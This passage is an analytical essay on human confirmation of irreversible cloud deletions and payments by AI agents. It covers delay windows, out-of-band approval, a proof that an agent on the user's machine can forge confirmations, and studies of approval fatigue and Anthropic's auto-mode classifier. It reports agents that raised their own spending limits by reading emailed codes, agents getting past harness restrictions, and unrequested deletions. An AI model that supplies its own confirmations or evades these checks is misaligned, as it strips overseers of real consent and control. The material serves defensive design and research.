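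Defenders of delay have a good reply to the main objection. Anybody who uses the data can notice that it has gone, and one administrator can then cancel the deletion, whereas approval depends on particular people reading a request correctly. If the service takes the data offline immediately, as KMS does with a key, users' complaints are a better warning than any email. Archives that nobody opens for months need a longer delay, but they are usually cheap to store for the extra weeks.

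### Erasure requests, payments and messages

Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, a company must erase a person's data "without undue delay" when that person has a valid claim to erasure, and must normally report the action it took within a month. A 48-hour delay fits easily within these limits. A 30-day wait before deleting an encryption key may run past a short month, though the data is unreadable from the first day and the company can choose a shorter wait. A seven-year compliance lock clearly doesn't fit if the locked files include the person's data and no other law requires the company to keep them.

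Defenders answer that a company should lock personal data only if it can later make that data unreadable. It can encrypt each customer's records under a separate key and destroy that key when the customer asks. Cloudaware's *[KMS.3] AWS KMS keys should not be deleted unintentionally* recognises such deliberate "cryptographic erasure" as a reason to delete a key. This method lets the company keep the lock and comply with the law, but anyone who can destroy keys can then make the locked records unreadable, so the company needs safeguards on key deletion.

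Payments and messages are harder to delay or undo. A customer who pays at a till needs the money to arrive immediately, and a warning about a security hole is little use if it goes out two days late. Recovering money already sent depends on the recipient, and people who have read a message still know what it said after it is deleted.

But many payments can wait. A company can hold an invoice that is due next month, and Bybit could have delayed every operation on its reserve wallet by a day, leaving time to notice an operation that replaced the wallet's code. For payments that can't wait, a company can limit the loss. An agent limited to spending 200 euros a day can lose no more than that each day until somebody looks at the account.

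Messages don't have a comparable limit, because one post can do all the harm. The usual answer is to let the agent write drafts and let only a person publish them. Withholding the permission from the agent makes that person an approver, since she reads each draft and decides whether to release it. The same thing happens when an agent that can't delete a volume asks its user to run the command. The user may know no more about the volume than someone approving the deletion on a phone.

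### Who may shorten the delay

People sometimes have good reasons to end a delay early. The customer in *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments* couldn't deploy a replacement service because the old volume still counted against a resource limit. The reply was that customers could not force the deletion. Other owners might need to remove stolen data or free a full disk.

By August, Railway's bot was telling customers that staff couldn't shorten the window either. But the simplified code in Abdelwahab's earlier post allows an override. A signal sent during the wait can replace the planned delayed deletion with another action. If the new action is a cancellation, Railway restores the volume. Otherwise, it stops waiting and destroys the volume. Abdelwahab doesn't say who may send the signal.

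If an operator can shorten a delay alone, the delay protects only against operators who don't think of shortening it. An agent that deleted a volume to free space may use a "delete now" option for the same reason. Asking it to state a reason or repeat the volume's name adds an in-band confirmation, which the agent can complete. Limiting the option to administrators doesn't help if the agent is using an administrator's credentials. The remaining choices, a device code, a phone approval or a second person, are all out-of-band confirmations.

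Defenders have two replies. The first is that any shortening of the delay should itself be delayed. If a company cuts its delay from 30 days to one, the change should take effect only after 30 days. An agent or intruder who changes the setting then gains nothing for a month, and others have time to reverse it. This protects the setting without requiring anyone's consent, but it doesn't help someone whose disk is full and who needs the space today.

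The other reply keeps human confirmation but requires it only for skipping the delay. If an agent deletes 200 old volumes in a month and only one must be deleted immediately, the approver receives one request instead of 200. She has more time to look up the volume, and the request is unusual enough to make her ask why.

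## Whether an AI agent can supply the confirmation itself

Asking for consent once a month instead of 200 times helps only if the approver gives the answer. An agent that can supply the answer itself can approve its one urgent deletion as easily as all 200 requests. The argument that out-of-band confirmation prevents this has four steps.

1. A service decides on the basis of the messages it receives. It cannot see who is at the keyboard, or whether anyone is.
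2. Suppose every message reaches the service through the machine where the agent works, and the agent can do anything there that its user can. Whatever the user would send to give her consent, the agent can send too.
3. The service then receives the same messages whether the user consented or the agent acted alone. If it accepts them in one case, it accepts them in the other. It could refuse them in both, but then no honest user could delete anything.
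4. The confirmation can therefore separate the two cases only if part of it comes from a place where the agent cannot act, such as a phone in the user's pocket.

Probability gives the same result. Let C stand for the confirmation arriving:

odds of consent after C = odds of consent before C × P(C | consent) / P(C | no consent)

Suppose 19 in every 20 deletion requests have the user's consent, so the odds of consent are 19 to 1. Users who consent always complete the confirmation. If an agent acting alone also completes it every time, as it can when the confirmation is a typed name, a completed confirmation leaves the odds at 19 to 1. If the agent could complete it only one time in a hundred, a completed confirmation would raise the odds to 1,900 to 1.

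If an agent could complete a confirmation but refrains nine times in ten, the fraction in the formula is 10, which is real evidence of consent. But that evidence depends on how one model behaves, and the service can't control which model its customer uses next month.

A secret that the user has memorized is safe from the agent only until she types it on the agent's machine, where the agent may be able to read it. A one-time code can't be reused, but the agent can still use it for an operation she didn't approve, as with MFA delete.

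The location of the check also matters. Many coding tools ask the user before they run a risky command, but the program that receives the answer runs on the same machine as the agent. The cloud service that carries out the deletion gets no information about whether anyone was asked. In *I-HITL* (short for "inalienable human-in-the-loop"), Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues (2026) describe this as a common weakness of approval systems for agents. They accept that sandboxes and limited permissions often keep the agent away from the approval, but consider them a weak foundation.

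### Eight confirmations compared

Except where noted, the agent in the table can use everything on its user's computer but has no access to her phone.

| Confirmation | Location of the secret | Must a person act? | Does the approval name the operation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed name | There is none, since the name is on the screen | No | Yes, it names the resource |
| Emailed code | In the mailbox | Only if the agent cannot open the mailbox | The email may, but the code usually doesn't |
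| Text message mirrored to the computer | On the phone and the computer | No | The message may, but the code usually doesn't |
| Code app on the same machine | On that machine | No | No |
| Code app on a separate phone | On the phone, and in any copy the owner made at set-up | Yes, to pass on the code | No |
| Hardware key that needs a touch | Inside the key | Yes, to touch it | The signature can cover the operation, but the key has no screen to show it |
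| Phone approval | On the phone | Yes, if software cannot press the button | Only if the approval is bound and the service writes the text |
| Second person | With the colleague, as a login or a device | Yes, the colleague | In an approval portal, yes, and otherwise only as the requester describes it |

The typed name is the weakest evidence of consent in the table, but it identifies what will be deleted, which a code from a separate phone does not. The highest grade of confirmation must identify the operation and prove that a person acted.

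An AI agent can supply an emailed code if the customer has connected it to her mailbox, and the service cannot check whether she has. The service therefore can't treat a correct code from any customer as proof that a human made the decision. The same problem applies to the two rows for code apps.

A hardware key that requires a touch shows that a person acted, because the secret never leaves the key and software can't press the button. But Breckenridge and colleagues rate such keys as insufficient, because the user has to rely on the agent's machine to see what her touch will approve. A key with its own trusted display would solve this.

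They also argue that a tap on a phone's touchscreen doesn't prove that a person acted, because software with enough permissions can tap it too. They accept a fingerprint reader or a physical button, which software cannot operate.

Breckenridge and colleagues give no rating for second-person approval, but the four steps apply to it too. A colleague's approval is useful because it comes from a machine the requester's agent can't reach. If the colleague also has an agent, working in a browser logged in to the approval portal, the service again has no way to distinguish the colleague's approval from the agent's. A company that gives agents to all its staff should therefore ask each approver for something the agent on the approver's own machine can't supply. Amazon's emailed code for approvers meets that condition only if the agent can't read the approver's email.

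Every row also depends on the service's fallbacks. Many phone-approval systems let a user who can't reach the app request a text message or code instead. Breckenridge and colleagues think that may be reasonable at login, where it is important to let locked-out users back in. But confirmation of an irreversible operation is only as strong as the weakest method the service still accepts, and a customer who has set up the strongest method may not know that the others are still available.

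### Three findings from October 2026

Breckenridge and colleagues tested ten models, and nine raised their own spending limit at least once when the confirmation code went to a mailbox they could read. The researchers also proved that no approval scheme is secure without a trusted party outside the agent's reach. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) found in *Approve What, Exactly?* that a second device added nothing measurable over a trusted prompt on the agent's own machine, but their simulations left that machine's display intact.

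The result on spending limits makes it hard to rely on an agent's restraint. A single failure was enough to put a model among the nine, so the result doesn't estimate how often such failures happen in ordinary use. More capable models were not clearly better or worse. Breckenridge and colleagues point out that a user may watch her agent respect a confirmation for months and conclude that the confirmation works, when she has only learned how that model behaves.

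The proof makes the four steps exact, but it depends on the same strong assumption, that the agent controls the user's whole machine. Many agents don't. An agent that can only fill in web pages, for example, does not control the operating system. Breckenridge and colleagues defend the assumption by pointing to how deeply companies now build agents into computers, and to evidence that agents don't always stay within their limits, including Anthropic's report that early versions of its model Claude Mythos Preview repeatedly got past restrictions in the software around it. The assumption seems reasonable for a company deciding how to protect the last copy of its data, but it is probably too pessimistic for everyday changes that anyone can undo.

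### Why the proof and the simulations agree

The proof requires a party outside the agent's reach, but that party can be inside the same computer. The proof is therefore compatible with the simulations, in which a separate device was useless. Breckenridge and colleagues suggest secure hardware attached to the user's machine, a device she carries, or a bank branch she visits in person.

In the simulations, the agent could write any request and any explanation, but it couldn't alter the prompt on the screen or answer it. The prompt was therefore already the trusted party that the proof requires, and adding a phone gave the user a second one that wasn't needed. Kodathala and colleagues report this as a negative result and explain that, with the display intact, the prompt on the machine is as good as a phone "by construction".

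They still see two reasons to have the phone. It keeps working if something takes over the computer, and it can hold a key that signs each approval, so an auditor or court could later check the signature without trusting the company's records. The simulations tested neither benefit.

Kodathala and colleagues apply the test of reach to a passkey, a login key stored on a device. It counts as a possession when a person logs in, but it gives no protection against an agent on the same machine. This suggests that moving the agent is a cheaper option than buying devices. If a company runs its coding agents on a remote server with no access to staff laptops, each laptop is a separate device from the agent's, so a prompt there is out-of-band.

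### What the trusted party must be able to do

A trusted device isn't enough on its own, because the agent might still impersonate the user to the device, or the device to the service. Breckenridge and colleagues work out exactly which links have to be safe. Write

- A: the device can show the user something the agent can't read
- B: the user can tell the device something the agent can't forge
- C: the service can send the device something the agent can't read
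- D: the device can send the service something the agent can't forge

A secure approval scheme then exists if and only if

(A or B) and (C or D)

A phone with a fingerprint reader and a trusted display gives B, because the agent cannot supply the user's fingerprint and the user can see what she is approving. A signature from a key inside the phone gives D, provided the service knows that the key is inside her phone. The service establishes this through attestation, which requires a certificate traceable to the phone's maker or the company behind its operating system.

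Ordinary phone-approval apps fall short here. Breckenridge and colleagues evaluated Cisco's Duo as an example and, because its code is closed, gave it the benefit of the doubt on several questions. They still rated it insufficient because a service that uses Duo receives only an "allow" or a "deny" and has no evidence of its own about where the key is. They add that a service willing to trust Duo to check the key's location could do better. That seems acceptable for many companies, which already trust a vendor of this kind with every login.

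Apart from their own system, the researchers found only three kinds of device that could meet the conditions: a token that banks issue to customers and two kinds of hardware wallet, all with their own screens. The wallets would also need a purpose-built app. The researchers' system, Countersign, runs on ordinary phones. It displays the exact text of the request and signs that text after the owner passes a fingerprint or face check. Its core takes about 800 lines of code on the server and 150 in each phone app, so development effort is a weak reason not to build something similar.

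Countersign relies on the phone's operating system to display the request accurately, and on an iPhone the service can't verify that nobody has tampered with that system. Android once had a feature that would have removed this dependence by having protected hardware draw the confirmation text and sign a record of it. Android's developers dropped the feature because few apps used it and it was expensive to maintain.

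### Users who hand over their codes

Some users would rather not be asked for confirmation. Suppose a developer wants her agent to delete old storage overnight, but a request for a code would stop the job. She connects the agent to the mailbox where the codes arrive, or moves her authenticator app onto the machine where the agent runs. The service still receives valid codes, but the agent supplies them while she is asleep.

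A user who lets an AI agent supply her confirmation codes can fairly say that the data and the risk are hers, provided nobody else depends on the data. But she has given a standing approval with no limit on the resource, the operation or the date, before knowing which volumes the agent would pick. Other people often depend on the data too. The people who couldn't find their bookings after the PocketOS deletion were customers of PocketOS's customers, and nobody had asked them. It would be better to give the agent its own narrow permission to delete old test storage, a permission her colleagues can see and withdraw, and to keep the codes for everything else to herself.

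Breckenridge and colleagues distinguish weak schemes, which are secure as long as the user keeps her secret to herself, from strong ones, which are secure even if she tries to pass it on, because the key can't leave the device. The same wallet can support either kind. If its owner can rebuild the signing key from a recovery phrase written on paper, she can also give that key to an agent, so the scheme is weak. If the hardware never releases the key, the wallet supports a strong scheme.

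The difference matters most after something has gone wrong. Under a weak scheme, where the agent can supply the confirmation itself, nobody can prove whether the user or the agent approved a disastrous deletion. A user who approved it can blame the agent, and an innocent user can't clear herself. With a strong scheme, the service has evidence that a person approved, although she may not have read the request. This assumes that an agent can't press a physical button, which is true of software on a laptop but not of an agent that controls a robot.

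Strong schemes are less convenient, which was the user's original complaint. If she loses the phone, there is no copy of the key, and she has to prove her identity and enrol a new device before she can approve anything. She can still lend the phone to someone else, unless it checks a fingerprint or face at every approval.

Warnings are the easier alternative. Circle, which provides digital wallets that agents can operate, now tells customers never to give an agent unrestricted access to their email, and to enter codes themselves. It added the warning after Breckenridge and colleagues reported their results to the company in September 2026. The researchers call the warning sensible but doubt that users will follow it, since an agent that can read email is more useful than one that can't. They are probably right, because the user has to remember the warning each time she connects a new tool,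 whereas a strong scheme leaves her with nothing she could hand over to the agent.

### What governments advised in 2026

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is the fullest official guidance on the question. The directorate wrote it with CISA and the National Security Agency in the United States and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The six agencies recommend that organisations use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) also advised introducing agents in stages when it announced the guidance on 1 May.

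The agencies use the deletion of important data as their example of the damage an agent's mistake can do. On approvals, they recommend that organisations

- prevent agents from carrying out high-impact actions without prior human approval
- leave the decision about when approval is necessary to the people who design or run the system, and never to the agent
- put a human checkpoint before actions where an error would be expensive, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records
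- hold any request to delete logs or audit records until a person has reviewed it
- classify actions by their likely impact and by whether anyone can reverse them

The agencies accept approval by several agents when the stakes are moderate, but also want a person's approval when they are high. This distinction is sound because a second agent on a separate machine may be out of the first one's reach, but adding it doesn't involve a human in the decision.

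The agencies don't specify the channel through which an approval should arrive. An organisation could believe it had followed their recommendation on prior approval by showing a prompt in the agent's own window or sending a code to a mailbox the agent reads. The agencies do recommend fresh cryptographic proof of the agent's identity before every privileged request, but that proof doesn't show whether anybody approved the request.

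The agencies partly fill this gap elsewhere in the guidance by recommending that organisations regularly test whether an agent can get around its safeguards, including human approval. Organisations that test honestly should find that a confirmation code offers very little protection if the agent can read the mailbox it is sent to.

The Australian Signals Directorate later repeated the principle. On 24 July it recommended human approval for "high-impact or sensitive actions" (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). On 11 August, in a notice about an incident in which it saw signs of agents pursuing goals in unintended ways, it advised keeping a human in the loop to review, approve and monitor what agents do (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026).

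Breckenridge and colleagues note a similar gap in the European Union's AI Act, which requires human oversight but doesn't define what counts as evidence of it. They suggest that signed approvals from a strong scheme could be that evidence, but concede that a signature doesn't show that the approver was paying attention.

### Tests that would settle the matter

Experiments can't overturn the proof, but they can show how often its assumption holds and how much it matters when it does. The most useful experiment would repeat the comparison by Kodathala and colleagues with a compromised display. Testers would compare a prompt on the agent's machine with a bound approval on a separate phone, first with the machine intact and then with the agent controlling its screen and keyboard. They can grant the agent that control in a closed test system, without finding out how an agent might obtain it.

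If the theory is right, the phone should make no difference on the intact machine and a large difference on the compromised one. If the phone did no better on the compromised machine, supporters of second devices would have to explain why. If it did much better, the remaining question would be how often agents gain that kind of control in practice. The makers of agents are best placed to find out, from their own incident records.

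Tests of restraint need far more trials than people tend to expect. Suppose a model leaves an available confirmation alone in every one of n trials. The highest rate r that is still compatible with this result, at 95% confidence, satisfies

(1 − r)^n = 0.05, so r ≈ 3/n

If an agent never supplies the confirmation itself in 300 trials, the true rate at which it does so could still be 1%. A company whose agents meet 10,000 confirmations a year could then have up to 100 operations that no person approved. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 such trials, repeated for every new model. Checking once per service whether the agent can reach any part of the confirmation is much easier.

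Researchers also need to measure what share of users run an agent that can read the mailbox, messages or code app where their confirmations arrive, which nobody seems to have done. Inspecting volunteers' settings would be more reliable than a questionnaire, since many people won't remember what they connected. A warning like Circle's may be enough if the share is 2%, but if it is half, services should stop accepting emailed codes for irreversible operations.

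A scheme that agents can't get around does little good if many customers avoid using it, so a field trial could then measure how many do. A cloud provider could require bound phone approvals for permanent deletion from some customers, leave others with codes, and count how many in each group ask for an exemption, create an unrestricted key for their automated jobs, or move to a competitor.

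## Whether people notice a bad request

Sending confirmation requests to a phone that an agent can't reach doesn't protect the data if the phone's owner approves every request. The proof by Breckenridge and colleagues establishes where a confirmation has to come from, but not whether the person who gives it has read the request. Supporters of out-of-band confirmation expect an approver who sees "prod-db and its 14 backups" to stop an agent that has picked the wrong disk. Defenders of delay expect her to tap Approve, as she did the last 50 times, and would rather keep the data long enough for somebody to notice it is missing.

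They disagree about the catch rate, the share of bad requests that an approver refuses. Researchers have measured it, or something close to it, for logins, bank payments and AI agents' commands. Nobody seems to have measured it for rare requests to delete the last copy of data.

### Logins the user did not start

Microsoft's *Defend your users from MFA fatigue attacks* (Weinert, 2022) cites studies in which about 1% of users accepted a simple approval request, such as a plain push approval, on the first try. It gives no sample size and doesn't describe the studies, so the figure is only a rough guide.

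Even if users accept only 1% of requests, an attacker with many stolen passwords can get into some accounts. Microsoft counted 382,000 fatigue attacks in a year, according to Dark Reading's *Microsoft Authenticator to Enforce Number Matching*. If each attack had consisted of a single request, a 1% acceptance rate would have let about 3,800 succeed. Attackers usually send more, as they did to the Uber contractor. If each request had an independent 1% chance of being accepted, a user who received 69 would have an even chance of accepting at least one. Real requests aren't independent, because some users give in to stop the requests and others call the IT department.

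The 1% figure is probably too favourable for agents. Someone who gets a login request when they aren't logging in has a clear sign that it is wrong, but a developer whose agent asks to delete a volume during a task she gave it is already expecting requests.

### Bank customers and altered payments

Banks have long sent customers a text message with the details of a payment and a code to release it. The customer is supposed to compare the account number in the message with the one she meant to pay before she copies the code into the bank's website. In *An Experimental Investigation of the Usability of Transaction Authorization*, AlZomai, Alfayyadh and colleagues (2008) ran a trial with 92 participants and altered the destination account in some payments to test whether people make this comparison.

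*Boosting usability for Protecting Online Banking Applications Against APTs* (Alhanahnah and Chadwick, 2016) reports two later trials of a simulated USB device that shows each payment and has buttons to accept or decline it. One version also read the payment aloud. In the first trial, ten master's students entered five payments with each version, and the bank's server changed one digit of one account number. In the second, paid online workers each used one version, and the server changed anything from one digit to the whole account number.

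| Trial | Change to the account number | People who missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Text message, 2008 | Half the digits | 21% |
| Text message, 2008 | One digit in eight | 61% |
| Students, display only | One digit | 70% |
| Students, display and speech | One digit | 40% |
| Online workers, display only | One digit to all of them | 88% |
| Online workers, display and speech | One digit to all of them | 67% |

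The online result looks worse than it should because of how Alhanahnah and Chadwick filtered the submissions, keeping only 413 of 2,249. They excluded workers who declined all five payments, since those workers probably hadn't read them, but had to keep workers who accepted all five, some of whom probably hadn't read them either. The comparison between the silent and spoken versions is more reliable, and speech helped. It also helped the students, although they all used the silent version first and may simply have improved with practice.

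Alzomai, Alfayyadh and Jøsang (2010), in *Display Security for Online Transactions*, blamed the repetition. People can tolerate checking one account number, but they become apathetic when they have to check one for every payment, and nobody compares long strings of digits reliably. The word "production" is easier to notice than a changed digit, so people should notice a bad deletion request more often than they noticed these bad payments, provided the request is well written. If it shows only a volume's identifier, they would probably notice no more often.

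Convenience features can lead people to skip the check altogether. Schneier on Security's *Perverse Vulnerability from Interaction between 2-Factor Authentication and iOS AutoFill* (2018) describes an iPhone feature that copies the code from a text message and offers it to the user, who then has no reason to open the message and see the transaction amount. An Approve button beside a shortened description on a phone's lock screen could similarly let people approve a deletion without seeing its full details.

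### People supervising AI agents

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports the experiment closest to an unwanted deletion. Yan had 113 Americans who don't work in software each supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. The assigned tasks required 11 of these actions. The other seven went beyond the tasks, including permanently deleting an old work timesheet.

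Some participants approved or refused each action individually. For others, a model let eight actions through and passed the other ten to them to decide, including all seven that nobody had asked for. A third group wrote rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. Everyone saw the same plain-language descriptions.

| Design | Approved the timesheet deletion | Approved any unrequested action they were asked about |
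|---|---|---|
| Person approves every action | 12 of 34 (35%) | 40% |
| Model passes on doubtful actions | 16 of 44 (36%) | 46% |
| Rules written beforehand | 17 of 29 (59%) | 67% |

At least a third of the people in each group approved a permanent deletion that they had not requested. The model correctly identified every unrequested action, but people then approved nearly half of them. Of the 140 rules that the rule-writers wrote, 114 were "ask", which put off the decision.

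The participants had nothing to lose, though, and some may have thought that clearing out an old timesheet was helpful. Yan counts any action outside the task as wrong, even if the participant wanted it. The gap between the designs is less certain than the overall level. Yan added people to the rule-writing group later without random assignment, and its members saw a request only where they had chosen "ask".

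Developers report being no more careful. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and found that 64% often approve at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. The share ranged from 21% for reading secret files to 36% for connecting to outside services, with destructive commands in between. Developers who read the agent's code carefully were only slightly less likely to approve actions this way (61%, against 67% of the rest). Those who inspect diffs, the line-by-line record of what changed, approved destructive commands without close review less often.

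Developers who knew about accidents weren't more careful either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear more stories and approve more requests. Publicity for cases like PocketOS may therefore do little to make people read approval prompts more carefully.

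These are self-reports, so people may be overrating their own oversight. In a study of 12 people, *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found that users often didn't realise their oversight had lapsed.

Records of real behaviour show a similar drift. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code that agents had submitted to public projects. Reviewers approved 27.9% of submissions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while their comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months, so the reviewers weren't becoming lenient in general. Some of the extra approvals may have been correct because the agents had improved, and Yu and colleagues had no measure of quality to rule this out.

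Code review also differs from approving a deletion because a reviewer has other evidence, such as test results. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) reports that some developers treat passing tests as a guarantee that code is correct. Someone approving a deletion can't run a test that shows whether anybody still needs a disk.

### What Anthropic's acceptance rates show

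By default, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code used to ask before it changed a file or ran a command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, an Anthropic study found that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. Cosmic, a software company, puts the share at over 40% by a user's 750th session.

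These rates show that people rarely refuse, but not whether they notice harmful requests. If one prompt in a thousand were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of all prompts. Most prompts concern routine commands, and Anthropic doesn't give a separate rate for deletions. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they do read some requests, but they probably reject most of those plans because they want something else done, not because they see danger.

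Anthropic's experiment is much better evidence. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers for what they thought was a general coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, whatever the tester chose. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

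Fatigue therefore explains only part of the failure, since about 83% of testers accepted the dangerous command even when they had seen few prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to care than Crane would have had about his customers' bookings. Anthropic was also testing a replacement for these prompts that it wanted to make the default. The prompt appeared in the tool the testers were working in, where they had been accepting harmless requests. A cloud provider's message on a phone might get more attention, but none of the experiments here tested one.

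### Forty requests a day and one a month

Let n be the number of requests an approver sees in a year, h the share that are harmful, and a her catch rate. The number of harmful operations that run is

n × h × (1 − a)

In this example, one approver sees 40 requests on each of 250 working days and another sees one a month. For both, one request in a thousand is harmful. The catch rates are assumptions. The 5% is the rate for Anthropic's testers after 50 prompts, applied to a different kind of request, and the 60% is a guess.

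| | 40 requests a day | One request a month |
|---|---|---|
| Requests a year | 10,000 | 12 |
| Harmful requests a year | 10 | 0.012 |
| Assumed catch rate | 5% | 60% |
| Harmful operations that run each year | 9.5 | 0.0048 |

The approver who sees one request a month lets through about 2,000 times fewer harmful operations, mostly because she receives far fewer requests. Her better catch rate, from paying closer attention, cuts failures only by a factor of 2.4.

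That larger gain is real only if somebody can undo the other 9,988 operations. If they are just as irreversible and run without approval, about ten harmful ones run each year, which is slightly worse than with the tired approver. Asking for approval less often works when the service chooses well what to ask about.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) goes further than AWS's warning about asking too often. It argues that a guard that refers hundreds of actions to a reviewer can be less safe than one that refers five.

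The 60% may also be much too high. At one request a month, the approver would see a harmful one about every 83 years on average, while her busy colleague would see one every 25 working days. Someone who has seen only good requests may read each one carefully and still not be looking for a bad one.

### What might raise the catch rate

The easiest proposal to implement is to ask less often. The falling catch rate among Anthropic's testers supports it, but in Yan's experiment, participants who wrote rules saw about 11 prompts instead of 18 and refused fewer unrequested actions. Each experiment took place within a single session, so they provide little evidence about how people respond to a request that arrives once a month.

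Another approach is to show what a command will do instead of the command itself. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and in 31 of them the prompt showed a command but not its effect. For example, a user who approves "python3 setup.py" authorizes whatever is in the script. In 80 reports, the user had turned approval off. A clear description seems to help, as speech did in the bank trials, but it isn't enough. Yan's participants read in plain words that the deletion was permanent, and more than a third still approved it. The Verifiable Action Card, which gives the best description, has been tested only with simulated users.

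Designers can also make a careless answer block the operation. Many German banks use Sm@rt TAN-plus, a device with a keypad and a slot for the customer's bank card. The customer retypes some of the payment details, and the card produces a code bound to them, much as the European payment rule requires. If malware has changed those details, the code won't match and the bank aborts the payment. Alhanahnah and Chadwick preferred this to their own talking device, because a customer who overlooks the altered payment still types the account she meant to pay.

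A deletion could work the same way. The approver would type the name of the volume she means to delete into an empty field on her phone, and the service would compare it with the agent's request. Unlike with the typed-name prompt, she would have to supply the name herself instead of copying it from the screen. If she thinks the agent is deleting staging-db, she would type that, and a request to delete prod-db would fail. She could still copy a name the agent has given her, but she would at least have to type "prod". Nobody appears to have tested this on people, and Alhanahnah and Chadwick didn't include Sm@rt TAN-plus in their trials.

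Limits on repeated requests have the best field evidence, although only for logins. Weinert reports, without giving figures, that number matching combined with showing the app and location on the phone eliminated fatigue attacks in live customer environments. He also recommends automatically changing a user's password when suspicious requests pile up, which stops an outsider from sending more.

An agent has a legitimate session, so a new password won't stop it. Instead, once a person rejects a request, the service could block further requests for the same volume until a person lifts the block. This may become more important, since *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to tire reviewers out.

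Other proposals change who reviews. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests rotating people between tasks, tracking how their acceptance rates change with fatigue, and keeping the reviewer separate from anyone who benefits from approval. A developer waiting for her agent to finish benefits from a quick approval, so she could not approve its deletions under this rule. Yu and colleagues also recommend rotation, and audits of anyone with a long run of approvals. These ideas are sensible, but neither work tests them.

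### A model in place of the approver

Anthropic has responded to unread prompts by asking people less often and having a model judge requests instead. New Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans have used this approach, called auto mode, by default since 14 August 2026. OpenAI's coding agent Codex has a similar mode called Auto-review.

In Claude Code's auto mode, edits inside the project folder and harmless operations such as reading a file run without a check. Every other action goes to a classifier, a model that decides whether to allow it. The classifier first applies a fast filter that errs towards blocking, and reasons through the case only if the filter flags the action. It reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't persuade it to allow a bad action. If it blocks an action, the agent receives the reason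 and has to look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

Anthropic defends this by arguing that the person who would otherwise approve commands isn't reading them. The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the 1,053 testers saw, and its block rate didn't fall as sessions grew longer. It stopped 800 that a tester had approved, while testers stopped only six that it had allowed. Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker than the experiment because users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm.

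The classifier did worse in an earlier test. Anthropic collected 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, and the classifier missed 17% of them, or about nine. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The classifier wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions.

The check might well have stopped the PocketOS deletion. Anthropic's examples of what auto mode blocks include an agent that hits an authentication error and starts searching files for other credentials. But Crane was using Cursor, and Railway had no way to make its customers' agents run such a check.

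In auto mode, a classifier estimates whether the user's earlier messages cover an action. Its verdict isn't a human confirmation, because it doesn't show that a device was present or that anybody agreed, and the cloud service never receives it. According to Anthropic, most of the misses it examined came from this estimate. The classifier recognised the danger but misjudged the consent, for instance by treating "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite a project's history. A confirmation exists to establish whether the user consents, which the classifier only guesses. Auto mode is better understood as a permission that the system withholds case by case.

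Anthropic called auto mode "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure", and still advises users to review high-stakes production changes themselves. However, most of its own testers were not careful reviewers.

A classifier may do more good by choosing which requests a person sees. If we again assume that its error rates hold for the 10,000 requests in the example above, it would flag about eight of the ten harmful requests and about 40 harmless ones. The approver would then see roughly one request a week, and one in six would be harmful. At a 60% catch rate, she would stop about five harmful operations a year, compared with one every two years for the tired approver.

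Letting the classifier's block stand would stop all eight bad requests, but also 40 legitimate operations a year. The person's job is to approve the legitimate ones, and each time she overrules a correct block she makes the system less safe. Yan's participants approved nearly half of the actions that the model had rightly passed to them. Auto mode has the same weakness when it returns to manual approval after repeated blocks, because it gives the user the decision when a refusal is most likely to be right.

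### A trial with rare deletions

A useful trial would test people at work, over months, on operations they believe are real. A cloud provider could run one with customers who agree that some requests over the next year will be tests. Each approver would receive real deletion requests on her phone and, at some point, one fake request to delete a production volume. If she approved it, the service would delete nothing and tell her it was a test. Anthropic's vendor used a similar method when it swapped the text of a prompt.

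The provider would show some approvers every deletion, up to dozens a day, and others only the irreversible ones. Within each group, some would see only the volume's name, some would also see its environment, backups and last use, and some would have to type the name. The trial should also count refusals of genuine requests, because an approver who refuses everything would catch every bad request.

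If 30% of approvers catch a false request on one screen and 50% catch it on another, a trial needs about 93 approvers per group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level, or about 560 for six groups. Each person can be tested only once or twice, because an approver who has just fallen for a false request will read the next one differently.

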